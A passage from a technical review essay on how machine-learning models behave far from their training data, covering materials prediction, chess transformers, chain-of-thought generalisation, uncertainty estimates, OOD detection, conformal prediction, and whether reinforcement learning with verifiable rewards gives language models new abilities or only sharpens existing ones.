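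A material can also have an extreme energy and still resemble the training data. The form of support vector regression used here predicts from a material's similarity to the training examples. Similarity fades with distance, so the prediction approaches a constant for a material unlike any of them. Sugiura and Mizoguchi acknowledge that the method works only if the new material is not too far from the data. Its success therefore suggests that most of these materials had familiar features in an unusual combination.

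The headline 68% reduction in error on the extreme alloys is relative to a fine-tuned network, which is a weak baseline. Always predicting the highest energy in the training data would give an error of at most 2.841 on those alloys, and the network's error was barely lower, at 2.778. Over all the newer alloys, the network's error was 0.876, while an older method based on decision trees had an error of 0.537. The new method's error was 0.296, which is still a large improvement over the older method.

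*Teaching AI to Venture into Uncharted Chemical Territory* (Wanjek, 2026) quotes Mizoguchi's conclusion that "more complexity is not the answer". This is only half right, because the complexity is still there in the features that the pretrained networks supply to the simple regression. With hand-made descriptions of the alloys instead, the same regression had an error of 2.262 on the extreme alloys.

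Predictions were poor for hosts made of yttrium and oxygen because hardly any of the layered compounds contained yttrium, although it was in the networks' original training data. Predictions were good for lithium, which was absent from the original data but common among the layered compounds. Carbon was common in both, so counting familiar elements would not have predicted the failure on graphite. Graphite was the only electrically neutral host, and its electrons spread across whole sheets of atoms instead of staying near one bond.

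Other methods have made similar partial progress. Segal (2025) reports that a model correctly identified three times as many of the materials with out-of-range properties when it used analogies between known and new materials. The Institute of Statistical Mathematics' *AI That Masters Predictions Beyond Existing Data* reports that training a model on extrapolation tasks improved its predictions outside the training region in almost all of more than 40 tests, though a model trained on data from that region still did better.

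### Legal moves and good moves

Chess allows separate tests of whether a model follows the rules and whether it plays well, because a legal move can still be bad. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to copy the moves of Stockfish, the strongest chess program. The model receives only the current board, does not search ahead, and can choose illegal moves. They removed every training position in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start, such as three queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour. This excluded 2.5 million of the 528 million positions. They then tested the model on such positions and on stranger ones.

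| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Familiar game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Puzzles of the kinds removed from training | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Game positions with too many pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Two kings, 2–4 rooks and 3–15 knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The model was much better at finding legal moves than good ones, probably because the rules for each type of piece can be learned separately. A knight moves the same way whether there are two on the board or fifteen, so most of what the model needs to find a legal move was in its training data. But whether a move is good depends on the whole position. All four of the model's illegal moves in the unfamiliar puzzles involved a pinned piece, one that cannot move without exposing the king, so legality there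 also depended on more than one piece.

The last column exaggerates the decline somewhat. Puzzles normally have one good move but starting positions have many, so a sensible player will often choose a different move from Stockfish there. The high legality rates are also less impressive over a whole game. In Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, 96% of the model's moves were legal. At that rate, if mistakes are independent, it would play 40 legal moves in a row in only about a fifth of games.

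Full games give a fairer picture of the model's play. Against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it came third of six in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960. In Horde, it came last of six against versions of a related program. Stockfish played the first ten moves for each side in the Chess960 games, which probably made the positions more like those in the model's training data. Against the people and programs on a public website, the model did nearly as well in Chess960 as in ordinary chess. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents also rely on memorised openings, so they too play worse in Chess960.

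### Reasoning one step at a time

If models learn rules in parts, a language model that writes out its reasoning might solve unfamiliar problems by joining familiar steps. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tested this with models they trained from scratch, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. The tasks used two operations on short strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places further on, and the other moves the first letter to the end. Applied in that order, they turn APPL into NCCY and then CCYN, and the model writes down both results.

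Two string operations can form four ordered pairs, counting repeats. A model trained on three of these pairs was always right on new strings for those three. On the fourth, which moves the first letter twice, it always wrote the correct intermediate step but gave the correct final answer in only 0.01% of cases. Another model was trained on the two operations in one order and tested on the reverse order. Its final answer was always right, because the order doesn't affect the result, but its intermediate step was always wrong, because it still applied the operations in the order it was trained on. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters.

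These shifts look very small to a person but are large relative to the training data, because a model that sees only three procedures can memorise all three, and training does little to make it learn what each operation does by itself. Zhao and colleagues repaired the failure by adding examples of the missing combination. About 1.5 in every 10,000 training examples were enough for the model to learn it quickly.

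They report similar trends after fine-tuning pretrained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. But *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Liang, Yuan and Zhou, 2026) reports much better results from a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters. Its tasks also apply operations to strings of symbols, but with five operations instead of two. At each step, the model writes down the current string and the remaining operations.

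| Fine-tuning data | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-step problems with written steps | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| Three-step problems, answers only | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |
| Single steps | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |

Liang and colleagues also prove a bound that explains why written steps help. The final answer can be wrong only if some step is wrong, and the first wrong step starts from a correct intermediate result, which is the kind of input the model trained on. When the model gets a step wrong, it assigns some correct token a probability of at most one half, so its loss on that token is at least $\ln 2$. With $k$ tokens per step and an average loss of $L$ per token, the chance of a wrong step is therefore at most $kL/\ln 2$. For 10 tokens per step and an average loss of 0.001, the bound is 1.4% per step and 13% over nine steps.

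The bound assumes that the steps of a long problem resemble those in training, but the results suggest that they do so only partly. If each step were as reliable as in the three-step problems, accuracy at nine steps would be about 98%, not 79%. A model trained only on three-step problems has never seen a list of nine remaining operations, so the early steps of a long problem are somewhat unfamiliar.

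Size alone cannot explain why this model succeeded where larger ones had failed. The most likely reason seems to be that its training data contained many more combinations of operations, which makes them harder to memorise, though neither study isolated this factor. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) also found success at longer problems in a transformer trained by reinforcement learning on problems of at most four steps. However, *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that models planning routes across a picture of a grid did worse when the start and goal were further apart than in training.

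"Mirage" is therefore too strong a word for written reasoning in general. For example, the proof of the cycle double cover conjecture was not in any model's training data. But it came from a search with many attempts, so we can't infer much from it about how often a model's first unchecked answer is right.

### Why the convex hull does not help

These studies measure distance by missing elements, extreme energies, odd positions or extra steps, and none of these scales can be compared with the others. The convex hull of the training data is little help as a common scale, even though every point is either inside or outside it. Balestriero and colleagues found that almost every test image lies outside the hull once there are enough features, which happens for geometric reasons.

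A point is outside the convex hull of the training data if it is more extreme than every training example in at least one direction. With one feature and 999 training examples, a new example from the same distribution has a 0.2% chance of having the highest or lowest value so far. With 1,000 independent features, it has an 86% chance of doing so on at least one of them. The chance of falling outside the hull is higher still, because a point is also outside if it is more extreme than every training example on a weighted combination of features.

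The theorem that Balestriero and colleagues cite, about points spread evenly through a ball, has a short proof in a slightly weaker form. For a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions, it goes as follows:

1. Take a new point at distance $r$ from the centre and slice the ball through that point, at right angles to the line from the centre. If no training example lies beyond the slice, the point is outside the hull.
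2. The part beyond the slice fits into a smaller ball of radius $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, so each training example has a chance of at most $(1-r^2)^{d/2}$ of landing there.
3. The chance that $r$ is below $1/\sqrt{2}$ is $2^{-d/2}$. Otherwise, the chance in step 2 is at most $2^{-d/2}$.
4. With $n$ training examples, the new point is therefore inside the hull with a probability of at most $(n+1)/2^{d/2}$.

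With 100 dimensions and a million training examples, the chance that a new point from the training distribution falls inside the convex hull of the training data is less than one in a billion. An ordinary test photograph and a frame of television static both fall outside the hull, so hull membership can't be used to decide which predictions to trust. A double exposure of two training photographs, however, lies inside the hull by definition, even if it looks like nothing in the training set.

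Like the bound by Ben-David and co-authors, the theorem by Zhao and colleagues adds a distance between the distributions to the training error and becomes useless for a large shift. The distance it uses is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. Total variation reaches its maximum as soon as the distributions do not overlap, so five-step problems and problems in another alphabet are equally far from a training set of three-step problems.

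### Fixing the distance in advance

A better test would measure distance in the model's own representation, as Li and colleagues did, but before anyone knew the errors. They introduced their measure to explain results that they already had, which leaves some freedom to choose a measure that fits. A stricter version would go as follows:

1. Train the model, freeze it and compute its representation of every training and test example.
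2. Sort the test examples into bands by how densely the training examples surround them, using the full representation instead of a two-dimensional picture.
3. Publish the bands and the error that would count as success in each.
4. Compare the predictions with the true answers, band by band, and do the same for a simple baseline model.

Low errors in the far bands would be evidence of real extrapolation and would support the view that the right structure can replace a trial. If errors there fell as the training set grew, it would be worth collecting more of the same kind of data. The hydrogen result suggests otherwise.

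High errors in the near bands would mean that the representation leaves out a difference that matters. A network that has learned to rely on colour will place a green 3 among the other green digits, even if its training data contained no green 3s. Distance in a model's own representation can therefore miss novelty that the model ignores, and only true answers reveal this. Each model also has its own representation, so an example can be near for one model and far for another. To compare two models fairly, researchers would have to repeat the test with each model's bands and check that the same model performs better both times.

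## Do uncertainty estimates hold far from the data?

A search guided by uncertainty relies most on its uncertainty estimates in regions without data, where nobody has checked them. If the estimate for a region is too high, the search wastes a few trials there before the results lower it. If the estimate is too low, the search avoids the region and never collects the data that would raise it.

### Ensembles that agree on a wrong answer

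The ReLU networks that Rocha and colleagues trained on $x^2$ between −3 and 3 continued beyond 3 in a nearly straight line. Suppose five such networks, differing only in their random starting weights, predict 26.8, 26.9, 27.0, 27.1 and 27.2 at $x = 6$. Their standard deviation is only 0.14, but the true value is 36. In any ensemble, the members' average squared error is the squared error of their average prediction (here 81) plus the variance of their predictions (here 0.02), and disagreement between members measures only the variance.

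The five networks share the larger error because they all consist of straight pieces and were all trained on the same curve, which has a slope of about 6 where the data end. New starting weights change neither, and adding more networks only gives a more precise estimate of the 0.02.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) show in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* that a shared error can also end up in the estimate of noise. They trained ten networks, each to predict a mean and a variance, on a curve with rapid wiggles and almost no noise on its left side. The networks smoothed over the wiggles. They disagreed little there, but their predicted variance was too high because it had to account for all the remaining error. For example, if the true value is always 1 and a network predicts 0.4, the best-fitting variance is 0.36 even without any noise.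 A search that avoids areas with high estimated noise would therefore avoid the left side of the curve, where it had the most to learn.

They also trained networks on 20 separate datasets from the same source, with ten random starts per dataset, to see how much predictions vary when the data vary too. The ordinary ensemble underestimated this variation because its members all used one dataset. Training each member on a random resample of the data did not fully solve the problem.

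Longer training can make an ensemble's disagreement less informative about its uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) describes a problem with a hidden bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In region A, where all the training examples lie, labels are fair coin flips. In region B, the label matches the hidden bit 90% of the time. The epistemic uncertainty about a label in B is therefore 0.368 nats, and examples from A never reduce it. Young trained ensembles of eight networks on many versions of this problem. As the networks learned to make the best prediction for B, which is 50%, their disagreement fell from 0.231 nats to 0.00035, while the epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368.

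For networks trained on a single dataset, Young analyses a linear model with more weights than examples. In directions that the data do not cover, the weights keep their random starting values, so the networks' disagreement there depends on how widely the programmer spread those values. Doubling the spread quadruples the variance of the predictions in those directions, even though the data are the same.

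### Larger models disagree less

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, found that disagreement also shrinks as models grow. The simplest case is an ensemble whose members are themselves groups of networks. As these groups get larger, their average predictions become more similar, so the disagreement between them approaches zero, even far from the data. Kirsch divided 24 image classifiers into groups of increasing size. As the groups grew, they disagreed less about unfamiliar photographs of house numbers, and their disagreement became slightly less useful for telling these photographs from familiar images.

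Kirsch suspects that a wide network does similar averaging internally. When he trained ensembles of ten networks on handwritten digits, the wider networks had about the same accuracy, but their predictions differed less on both digits and pictures of clothes. He then found ten different subsets of one wide network's weights that could each classify digits. Their predictions differed almost as much as those of ten separately trained networks of the same width. This fits his explanation but does not prove it, especially since the predictions of networks that wide already differed little.

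However, the wider ensembles were slightly better at separating digits from clothes. Disagreement had fallen, but it still ranked unfamiliar pictures above familiar ones. Kirsch notes that Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) found that the same kind of detection got much worse for networks trained on colour photographs, so the ranking does not always hold.

A search that goes where disagreement is highest only needs disagreement to rank inputs correctly by uncertainty. An upper confidence bound also needs the uncertainty to have the right scale, because it adds uncertainty to the predicted value. In the earlier Gaussian-process example, the more uncertain input scored 11 and the other scored 10. If both uncertainties had been a third as large, the scores would have been 7 and 8.7, and the search would have chosen the input with the higher prediction.

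More data can have a similar effect. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a Bayesian final layer to distinguish aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training images, the range of plausible weights narrowed, and the model's uncertainty became less useful for identifying images of anything else.

Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, points out that many settings of a large network's weights can represent the same function, so variation in predictions may not show all the uncertainty about the weights. This uncertainty matters to a search only if different weights give different predictions somewhere the search might go.

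### Confidence, familiarity and likelihood

A search could instead use a detector that flags OOD inputs. Many detectors use a classifier's confidence, on the assumption that it will be low for unfamiliar inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues argue that confidence reflects which of the classifier's labels fits best, whereas the user wants to know whether the input comes from another distribution. A network trained to tell cats from dogs need not learn what distinguishes both from an aeroplane, so it may confidently label an aeroplane as a cat.

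In a test of 14 image models, thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. Conversely, photographs containing several kinds of object often looked unfamiliar because more than one label was correct.

Detectors that measure distance in a network's features also missed unfamiliar images. In one test, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks placed dogs among the cats in its feature space. A random dog image had only a 0.537 chance of scoring as more unfamiliar than a random familiar image, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Larger models learned more useful features, but even the largest model's features could not be used to tell some unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

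An exploring system has a slightly different aim from a detector. It doesn't need to know that an image is new if its prediction is already right, and a new image may teach it nothing. But the dogs show a problem for both. If every model in an ensemble can choose only among aeroplane, cat and truck, more training may make them all label the dogs "cat", and a system searching for disagreement would miss them.

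Density models can fail to detect unfamiliar inputs, even though they seem better suited to the task because they estimate how likely an input is under the training distribution. In 2019, Eric Nalisnick and co-authors found that several such models, trained on photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers, which were smoother and less varied.

One reason this can happen is that the most likely single input need not resemble a typical one. If pixels are independent and their brightness is normally distributed, the most likely image has every pixel at its average value. With 10,000 pixels, this image's log-likelihood is about 5,000 nats higher than that of a typical image, yet a plain grey image would practically never occur in the training data.

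Li, Lu and colleagues add that even a perfect density model can be a poor detector of unfamiliar inputs. In their example, familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. A model with the correct curve for familiar inputs assigns −2 and 2 the same density, although 2 is much more likely to be unfamiliar. It ranks a random unfamiliar input as less likely than a random familiar one 85.5% of the time. A wrong model, centred far to the left, does so 92.1% of the time, because its density falls as inputs move to the right. But that model would fail if the unfamiliar inputs lay to the left. The best detector therefore depends on where the unfamiliar inputs are, which a searcher does not know in advance.

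### Constant predictions and runaway confidence

*Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang et al., 2023) found that networks' predictions often move towards a constant as inputs become less familiar. This constant was usually close to the best guess one could make from the training answers without seeing the input. For numerical predictions with squared error, that is the average training answer. Kang et al. explained that unfamiliar inputs tend to produce weaker features, so the network's constant terms determine the output.

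A poor guess can look stable when the members of an ensemble agree on it. Suppose the training answers average 3 and every member predicts almost exactly 3 for an input unlike the training data. Their disagreement is close to zero, whatever the right answer is. In classification, if two classes are equally common and every member drifts to 50%, the mutual-information score is 0, as it is for a fair coin, so a search guided by that score would avoid the region.

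This finding is compatible with the straight-line behaviour of ReLU networks because the two concern different kinds of unfamiliar input. Multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers generally makes a ReLU network's features grow, while blurring or distorting a photograph can weaken them. For example, a classifier with two equally common classes might give one of them a probability of $1/(1+e^{-2h})$, where $h$ is the strength of a feature. A familiar input with $h = 1$ gets 88%. If an unfamiliar input weakens the feature to $h = 0$, the probability falls to 50%, and if it strengthens the feature to $h = 3$, the probability rises to 99.8%. Unfamiliar inputs can therefore make a network either less or more confident, depending on how they affect its features, and the confidence doesn't show whether the answer is right in either case.

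### What counts as noise

Even an accurate estimate is useful only if it measures uncertainty that the search can reduce. Whether something is noise depends partly on the learner, as with the digits of $\pi$. A pseudo-random number generator, which produces random-looking numbers by a fixed rule, shows how much difference one assumption can make. A very small one multiplies the last number by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after division by 16. Starting from 0, it gives 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, 1 and so on, producing all 16 possible numbers before it repeats.

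A learner that can only count how often each number occurs will give each a probability of 1 in 16, so the sequence will always look like noise to it, at 4 bits per number. Another learner assumes that each number comes from multiplying the previous one by a constant, adding a second constant and taking the remainder after division by 16. It needs only the first three numbers, 0, 3 and 2, to predict the rest without error. The step from 0 to 3 shows that the rule adds 3, and the step from 3 to 2 is then possible only if it multiplies by 5.

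Uncertainty also depends on what the learner can observe. Someone who sees only whether each number is at least 8, and remembers only the latest result, finds that a number below 8 is followed by another below 8 five times in eight. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) describes how adding a measurement to each example in a dataset can separate two classes that overlapped, which reduces the apparent noise. But the same examples are then spread over a larger space, so epistemic uncertainty rises.

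Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that researchers use these two terms for too many different quantities. They would start from the decision that a prediction is for. Once someone has chosen a loss function, a learning method and a plan for collecting data, the reducible uncertainty about a quantity $z$ is

$$h[p_n(z)] - \mathbb{E}\,h[p_{n+m}(z)].$$

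Here $p_n$ is the prediction after $n$ observations, and $h$ is the loss that the learner expects from its best decision. The second term is the average of $h$ after $m$ more observations collected according to the plan. With squared error, $h$ is the variance of the prediction, and with logarithmic loss it is the entropy.

On this account, the BALD score is only an estimate of reducible uncertainty, and can be a bad one. In simple simulations by Bickford Smith and colleagues, BALD was a poor estimate of how much uncertainty would eventually disappear, but a better estimate of how much the next observation would reveal about the model's parameters. They think this explains why BALD still works well for choosing data one step at a time.

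Young proves that two common definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict. One equates it with the mutual-information score, and the other with the uncertainty that more training data would remove. In a version of the hidden-bit problem where labels in region B always match the bit, all the uncertainty about B is epistemic by the first definition and none of it by the second. Young therefore distinguishes uncertainty that requires more data from uncertainty that requires different data. In the version where labels in B match the bit 90% of the time, ten samples from B are guaranteed to reduce the expected uncertainty from 0.368 nats to at most 0.006. If only one training example in a thousand came from B, the same guarantee would require almost 13,000 examples.

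The replies disagree about how much of the old division to keep. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, would keep the terms but want researchers to specify the source of uncertainty and the task the estimate is for. They cite tests of twelve methods whose estimates of the two kinds had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so the methods hardly separated them. Aldoma, Gurbindo and Brando, in *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, would add uncertainty about the domain as a third kind.

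Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, defend the existing measures as consequences of choosing a loss function. For each suitable loss, they divide a model's expected loss into an epistemic term, an aleatoric term and a bias. Different losses give different measures, so the measures need not contradict one another. The model can calculate the first two terms itself, but not the bias, which depends on the true distribution. The decomposition resolves much of the argument over definitions, but it doesn't help with the five networks that predict 27, because nearly all of their error is bias.

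Separating noise from reducible uncertainty helps a search when the noise is obvious and plentiful. Mavor-Parker and colleagues built agents that learned to ignore television static by subtracting estimated noise. In an unfamiliar region, though, a system that labels something as noise also assumes that no better model or measurement would explain it.

### Estimates that grow with distance

One defence is to use a model whose uncertainty rises as inputs get further from the data. A Gaussian process with a standard similarity function does this automatically. *Unified Uncertainty Calibration* (2023) describes methods for neural networks that need less computation, such as measuring the distance from an input's features to the nearest class average or the nearest stored examples. The random cosine functions of Diaz-Bone and colleagues serve the same purpose in exploration.

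These models protect against false agreement in empty regions, but they depend on a distance measure that captures the differences that matter. A distance based on the features of the network that placed dogs among cats would also place them there. Distance can also make a search too cautious. Rocha and colleagues describe a wave whose ripples get closer together away from a centre. Once a program had recovered the exact rule, the training data determined the answers to 56.3% of distant queries. Distance-based estimates rated those queries as the most uncertain, while ensembles gave wrong answers to them with high confidence.

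Distance from the data is still the safer signal when nobody knows the rule, since it at least directs the search to untried places. But it measures lack of coverage and doesn't show whether the learner would learn anything from a trial.

### Conformal prediction under shift

*Conformal prediction* puts a margin of error around any model's predictions without relying on the model's own uncertainty estimates. Suppose someone sets aside 99 examples, measures the model's error on each, and uses the 90th smallest error as the margin. If a new case comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it falls within the margin at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the model is inaccurate, because its larger errors produce a wider margin.

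This argument fails if the new case comes from another distribution. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Ryan Tibshirani and co-authors, 2019) repairs it for cases where the distribution of inputs changes but the rule linking inputs to answers does not. The method gives each example a weight $w(x)$, the probability density of its input in the new distribution divided by that in the old one. It treats the new case, which has its own weight, as an error of unlimited size, and the margin has to cover 90% of the total weight.

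If the 99 examples each have a weight of 1 and the new case has a weight of 5, the margin becomes the 94th smallest error. If the new case has a weight above 11, it makes up more than 10% of the total, and the margin becomes infinite. An infinite margin is valid but doesn't help a search choose between two distant candidates. Outside the support of the old distribution, the ratio has no finite value and the guarantee no longer applies.

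The method also requires knowing the weights or estimating them well, and they keep changing when a search chooses each input based on earlier results. The guarantee is an average over new cases, so it can hold overall while failing in one region. As Jiménez and colleagues point out, conformal prediction does not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. A wide margin could therefore come from a lack of data or from noise in the outcomes.

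### Checking the estimate with fresh samples

A few trials just outside the data can test an uncertainty estimate, in the same region where Aguilar and colleagues would test a choice of features. The test divides each trial's squared error by the variance that the model predicted, including any noise. If the variances are right and the errors are normally distributed and independent, these ratios average about 1. With ten trials, their average would exceed 1.83 only 5% of the time.

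Like that test, the check gives little information about points further out. The networks trained on $x^2$ are wrong by about 0.25 at $x = 3.5$ and by 9 at $x = 6$. If their predictions at 3.5 had a standard deviation of 0.2, the ratio there would be about 1.6, which would not indicate a problem. At 6, with a standard deviation of 0.14, the ratio would be more than 4,000. A search that relies on this check has to repeat it each time it moves outward.

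An experiment could measure how far from the data uncertainty estimates remain useful. It would need a simulator that gives true answers with little computation and contains patches of pure noise whose locations only the experimenters know. The experimenters would train ensembles of several widths and a distance-aware model, and record their uncertainty for candidate trials at increasing distances from the data. They would then run each trial, retrain a copy of the model on the result and measure how much its error fell on other points in the same region.

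A search could use an estimate to choose distant trials if it ranked them by this improvement better than plain distance did. For the estimate to be useful in an upper confidence bound, or in deciding when to stop exploring, the actual errors would also have to be about as large as it predicted. If the estimate ranked trials no better than plain distance beyond a certain point, the search might as well use distance there. Repeating the experiment with wider networks would show whether Kirsch's collapse affects only the scale of the estimates or also the choice of trials.

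## Does reinforcement learning take language models beyond what they could already do?

A search with unreliable uncertainty estimates can still try things and keep whatever passes a test. Reinforcement learning trains language models in much the same way, so we can use them to check the view that discovery comes from trial and testing. If that view is right, a trained model should solve problems that its *base model*, the same model before this training, could not. Researchers disagree about how often that happens.

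### How a verifier trains a model

The method is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. It needs problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with a known result or programming tasks with tests. In GRPO, the version that most of the studies below used, training repeats four steps:

1. The model writes a group of attempts at one problem, often eight or sixteen.
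2. A verifier gives each attempt a reward $r_i$ of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training program calculates the advantage of each attempt, $A_i = (r_i - \bar r)/s$, where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is the standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the model's weights so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage become less likely.

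If one attempt in a group of eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65 and each of the others has −0.38. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calculates that 92.3% of groups of eight contain no success if the model solves the problem once in 100 attempts, and that only about one group in 1,250 contains any if it solves the problem once in 10,000.

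### Telling sharpening from discovery

A model's accuracy on a single attempt can rise for two reasons. The model may give correct answers more often on problems that it already solved occasionally, which researchers call *sharpening*. Or it may have learned to solve problems that were beyond it before. To tell these apart, researchers give both models many attempts and compare their *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt,

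$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k,$$

and its score on a benchmark is the average over all the problems.

Suppose a base model solves half the problems in a test 30% of the time and the other half 1% of the time. Training raises the first rate to 80% but lowers the second to 0.1%.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 15.5% | 51.0% | 73.7% | 96.2% |
| After training | 40.1% | 50.4% | 53.1% | 61.3% |

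With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves far more problems than the base model. With eight attempts the two are almost level, and with 256 the base model solves many more. Training has sharpened this model and made some problems harder for it to solve. If training had led to a discovery, the trained model would solve problems that the base model fails on every attempt.

What a model could already do depends on how many attempts it is allowed. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, note that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random text would include a correct solution. Comparing models before and after reinforcement learning is therefore only useful for a number of attempts that is practical to run, such as 128 or 1,024.

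### The evidence for sharpening

Yue and colleagues compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other teams had trained by RLVR. On mathematics benchmarks, the trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them at tens to hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. The researchers found the same pattern in programming and questions about images.

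In mathematics, a model can reach the right number by wrong reasoning, and is more likely to do so at least once over many attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest questions that each model had solved in a set of school mathematics problems. The base and trained models had solved 25 such questions each, with valid reasoning at least once on 24 and 23 of them, respectively. Lucky guesses don't explain the base model's score on this set. In programming, a guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

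Zhou's experiments suggest that training can make a model less likely to solve problems it rarely solved before. Zhou trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with three random seeds. Its pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, while its pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3%, a drop about as large as the variation between seeds. But in a separate set of 3,000 problems, pass@256 fell by 39 percentage points on those that the base model solved less than 10% of the time but often enough to have more than a 40% chance of success within 256 attempts. The exact size of this loss is uncertain, because the paper reports 654 lost problems in this group but only 201 in all groups together.

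Zhou thinks a rare correct method becomes less likely because the model also trains on other problems, and it uses the same weights for all of them. As it trains on problems it can solve, it becomes more certain of its usual methods on all problems, and the rare method can disappear before any group includes it. A group in which every attempt fails does not by itself make the rare method less likely.

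To test this, Zhou sampled eight of the base model's attempts at each training problem. If all eight failed, the program left out the reward for that problem and penalised the model for drifting from the base model's answers to it. This raised pass@1 to 29.0% and pass@256 to 73.0%, and removed the loss on rarely solved problems. Treating a random 70% of the problems this way gave only 22.4% and 69.7%, though Zhou ran that comparison once. Ordinary training does not always cause this loss, since it raised both pass@1 and pass@256 on an easier benchmark.

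A limit on the length of answers can also make sharpening look like new ability. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the models they started from, all of which write long chains of reasoning before they answer. If a model finishes 60% of its answers within the limit and half of those are correct, it scores 30%. If it learns to finish 90% and half are still correct, it scores 45% without reasoning any better. With limits of roughly 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, changes in how many answers the models finished accounted for 82% of the change in scores, and the starting models closed most of the gap when Yang gave them more tokens.

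Yang also measured *reach*, the part of the gain that came from problems on which the starting model had finished eight attempts and got all of them wrong. The measure subtracts the equivalent losses, from problems that the starting model solved and the trained model got wrong all eight times. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Eight attempts are too few to show that a model can't solve a problem, because a model that succeeds once in 100 attempts would usually fail all eight. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, just 3.5% held up when Yang drew more attempts or read the solutions.

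### From no success to mastery

These studies show what common training recipes have done, but reinforcement learning may be able to do more. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, looked for tasks that a base model could not solve at all. Their benchmark, DELTA, includes puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a text language for describing the factories and created new kinds of puzzle, so the model could not have seen solutions in this form.

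In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept robots whose tape contains a given sequence of colours. A base model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts. Training with a pass/fail reward got nowhere, as one would expect when every group fails. The researchers then trained the model in two stages:

1. They rewarded each program for the share of test cases that it passed. If eight programs pass between zero and three of ten test cases, their rewards differ, and the model can learn from the group even though no program works. Progress stopped after about 100 steps, with almost no complete solutions.
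2. They switched to a pass/fail reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of the programs passed every test case. Then the success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

After this training, the model solved all the test puzzles in the family. If the base model failed 128 times on each of the 100 test puzzles, its average success rate was probably below 1 in 4,000. It might still have found solutions in a million attempts, but going from such a low rate to near-certain success is discovery for any practical purpose.

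Partial credit did not always work. On a harder family from the same game, the share of test cases passed rose slightly and then levelled off, and no program passed them all. Sun, Cao and colleagues also tried training on easier puzzles first. Training on matching colour patterns led to near-complete success on the original family, while training on reading colours as binary numbers, about as difficult, did not. The preparation had to involve similar reasoning, and someone had to know which puzzles required it.

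### Hints that vary the attempts

When partial credit is unavailable, varying a model's attempts can make a first success more likely. In *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave the model a short hint on some attempts, naming a technique such as "generating functions". Another language model proposed two hints per problem without having to solve it. If a hint raises the success rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts rises from 0.8% to 34%.

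During training, each attempt had a 50% chance of getting a hint. An extra term in the training objective taught the model to produce the successful solutions without the hint, since it would not get hints in later use. A model with 4 billion parameters, trained this way with eight attempts per problem, averaged 48.9% on five mathematics benchmarks when tested with a single attempt per problem. Ordinary training reached 45.4% with eight training attempts per problem and 48.7% with 32.

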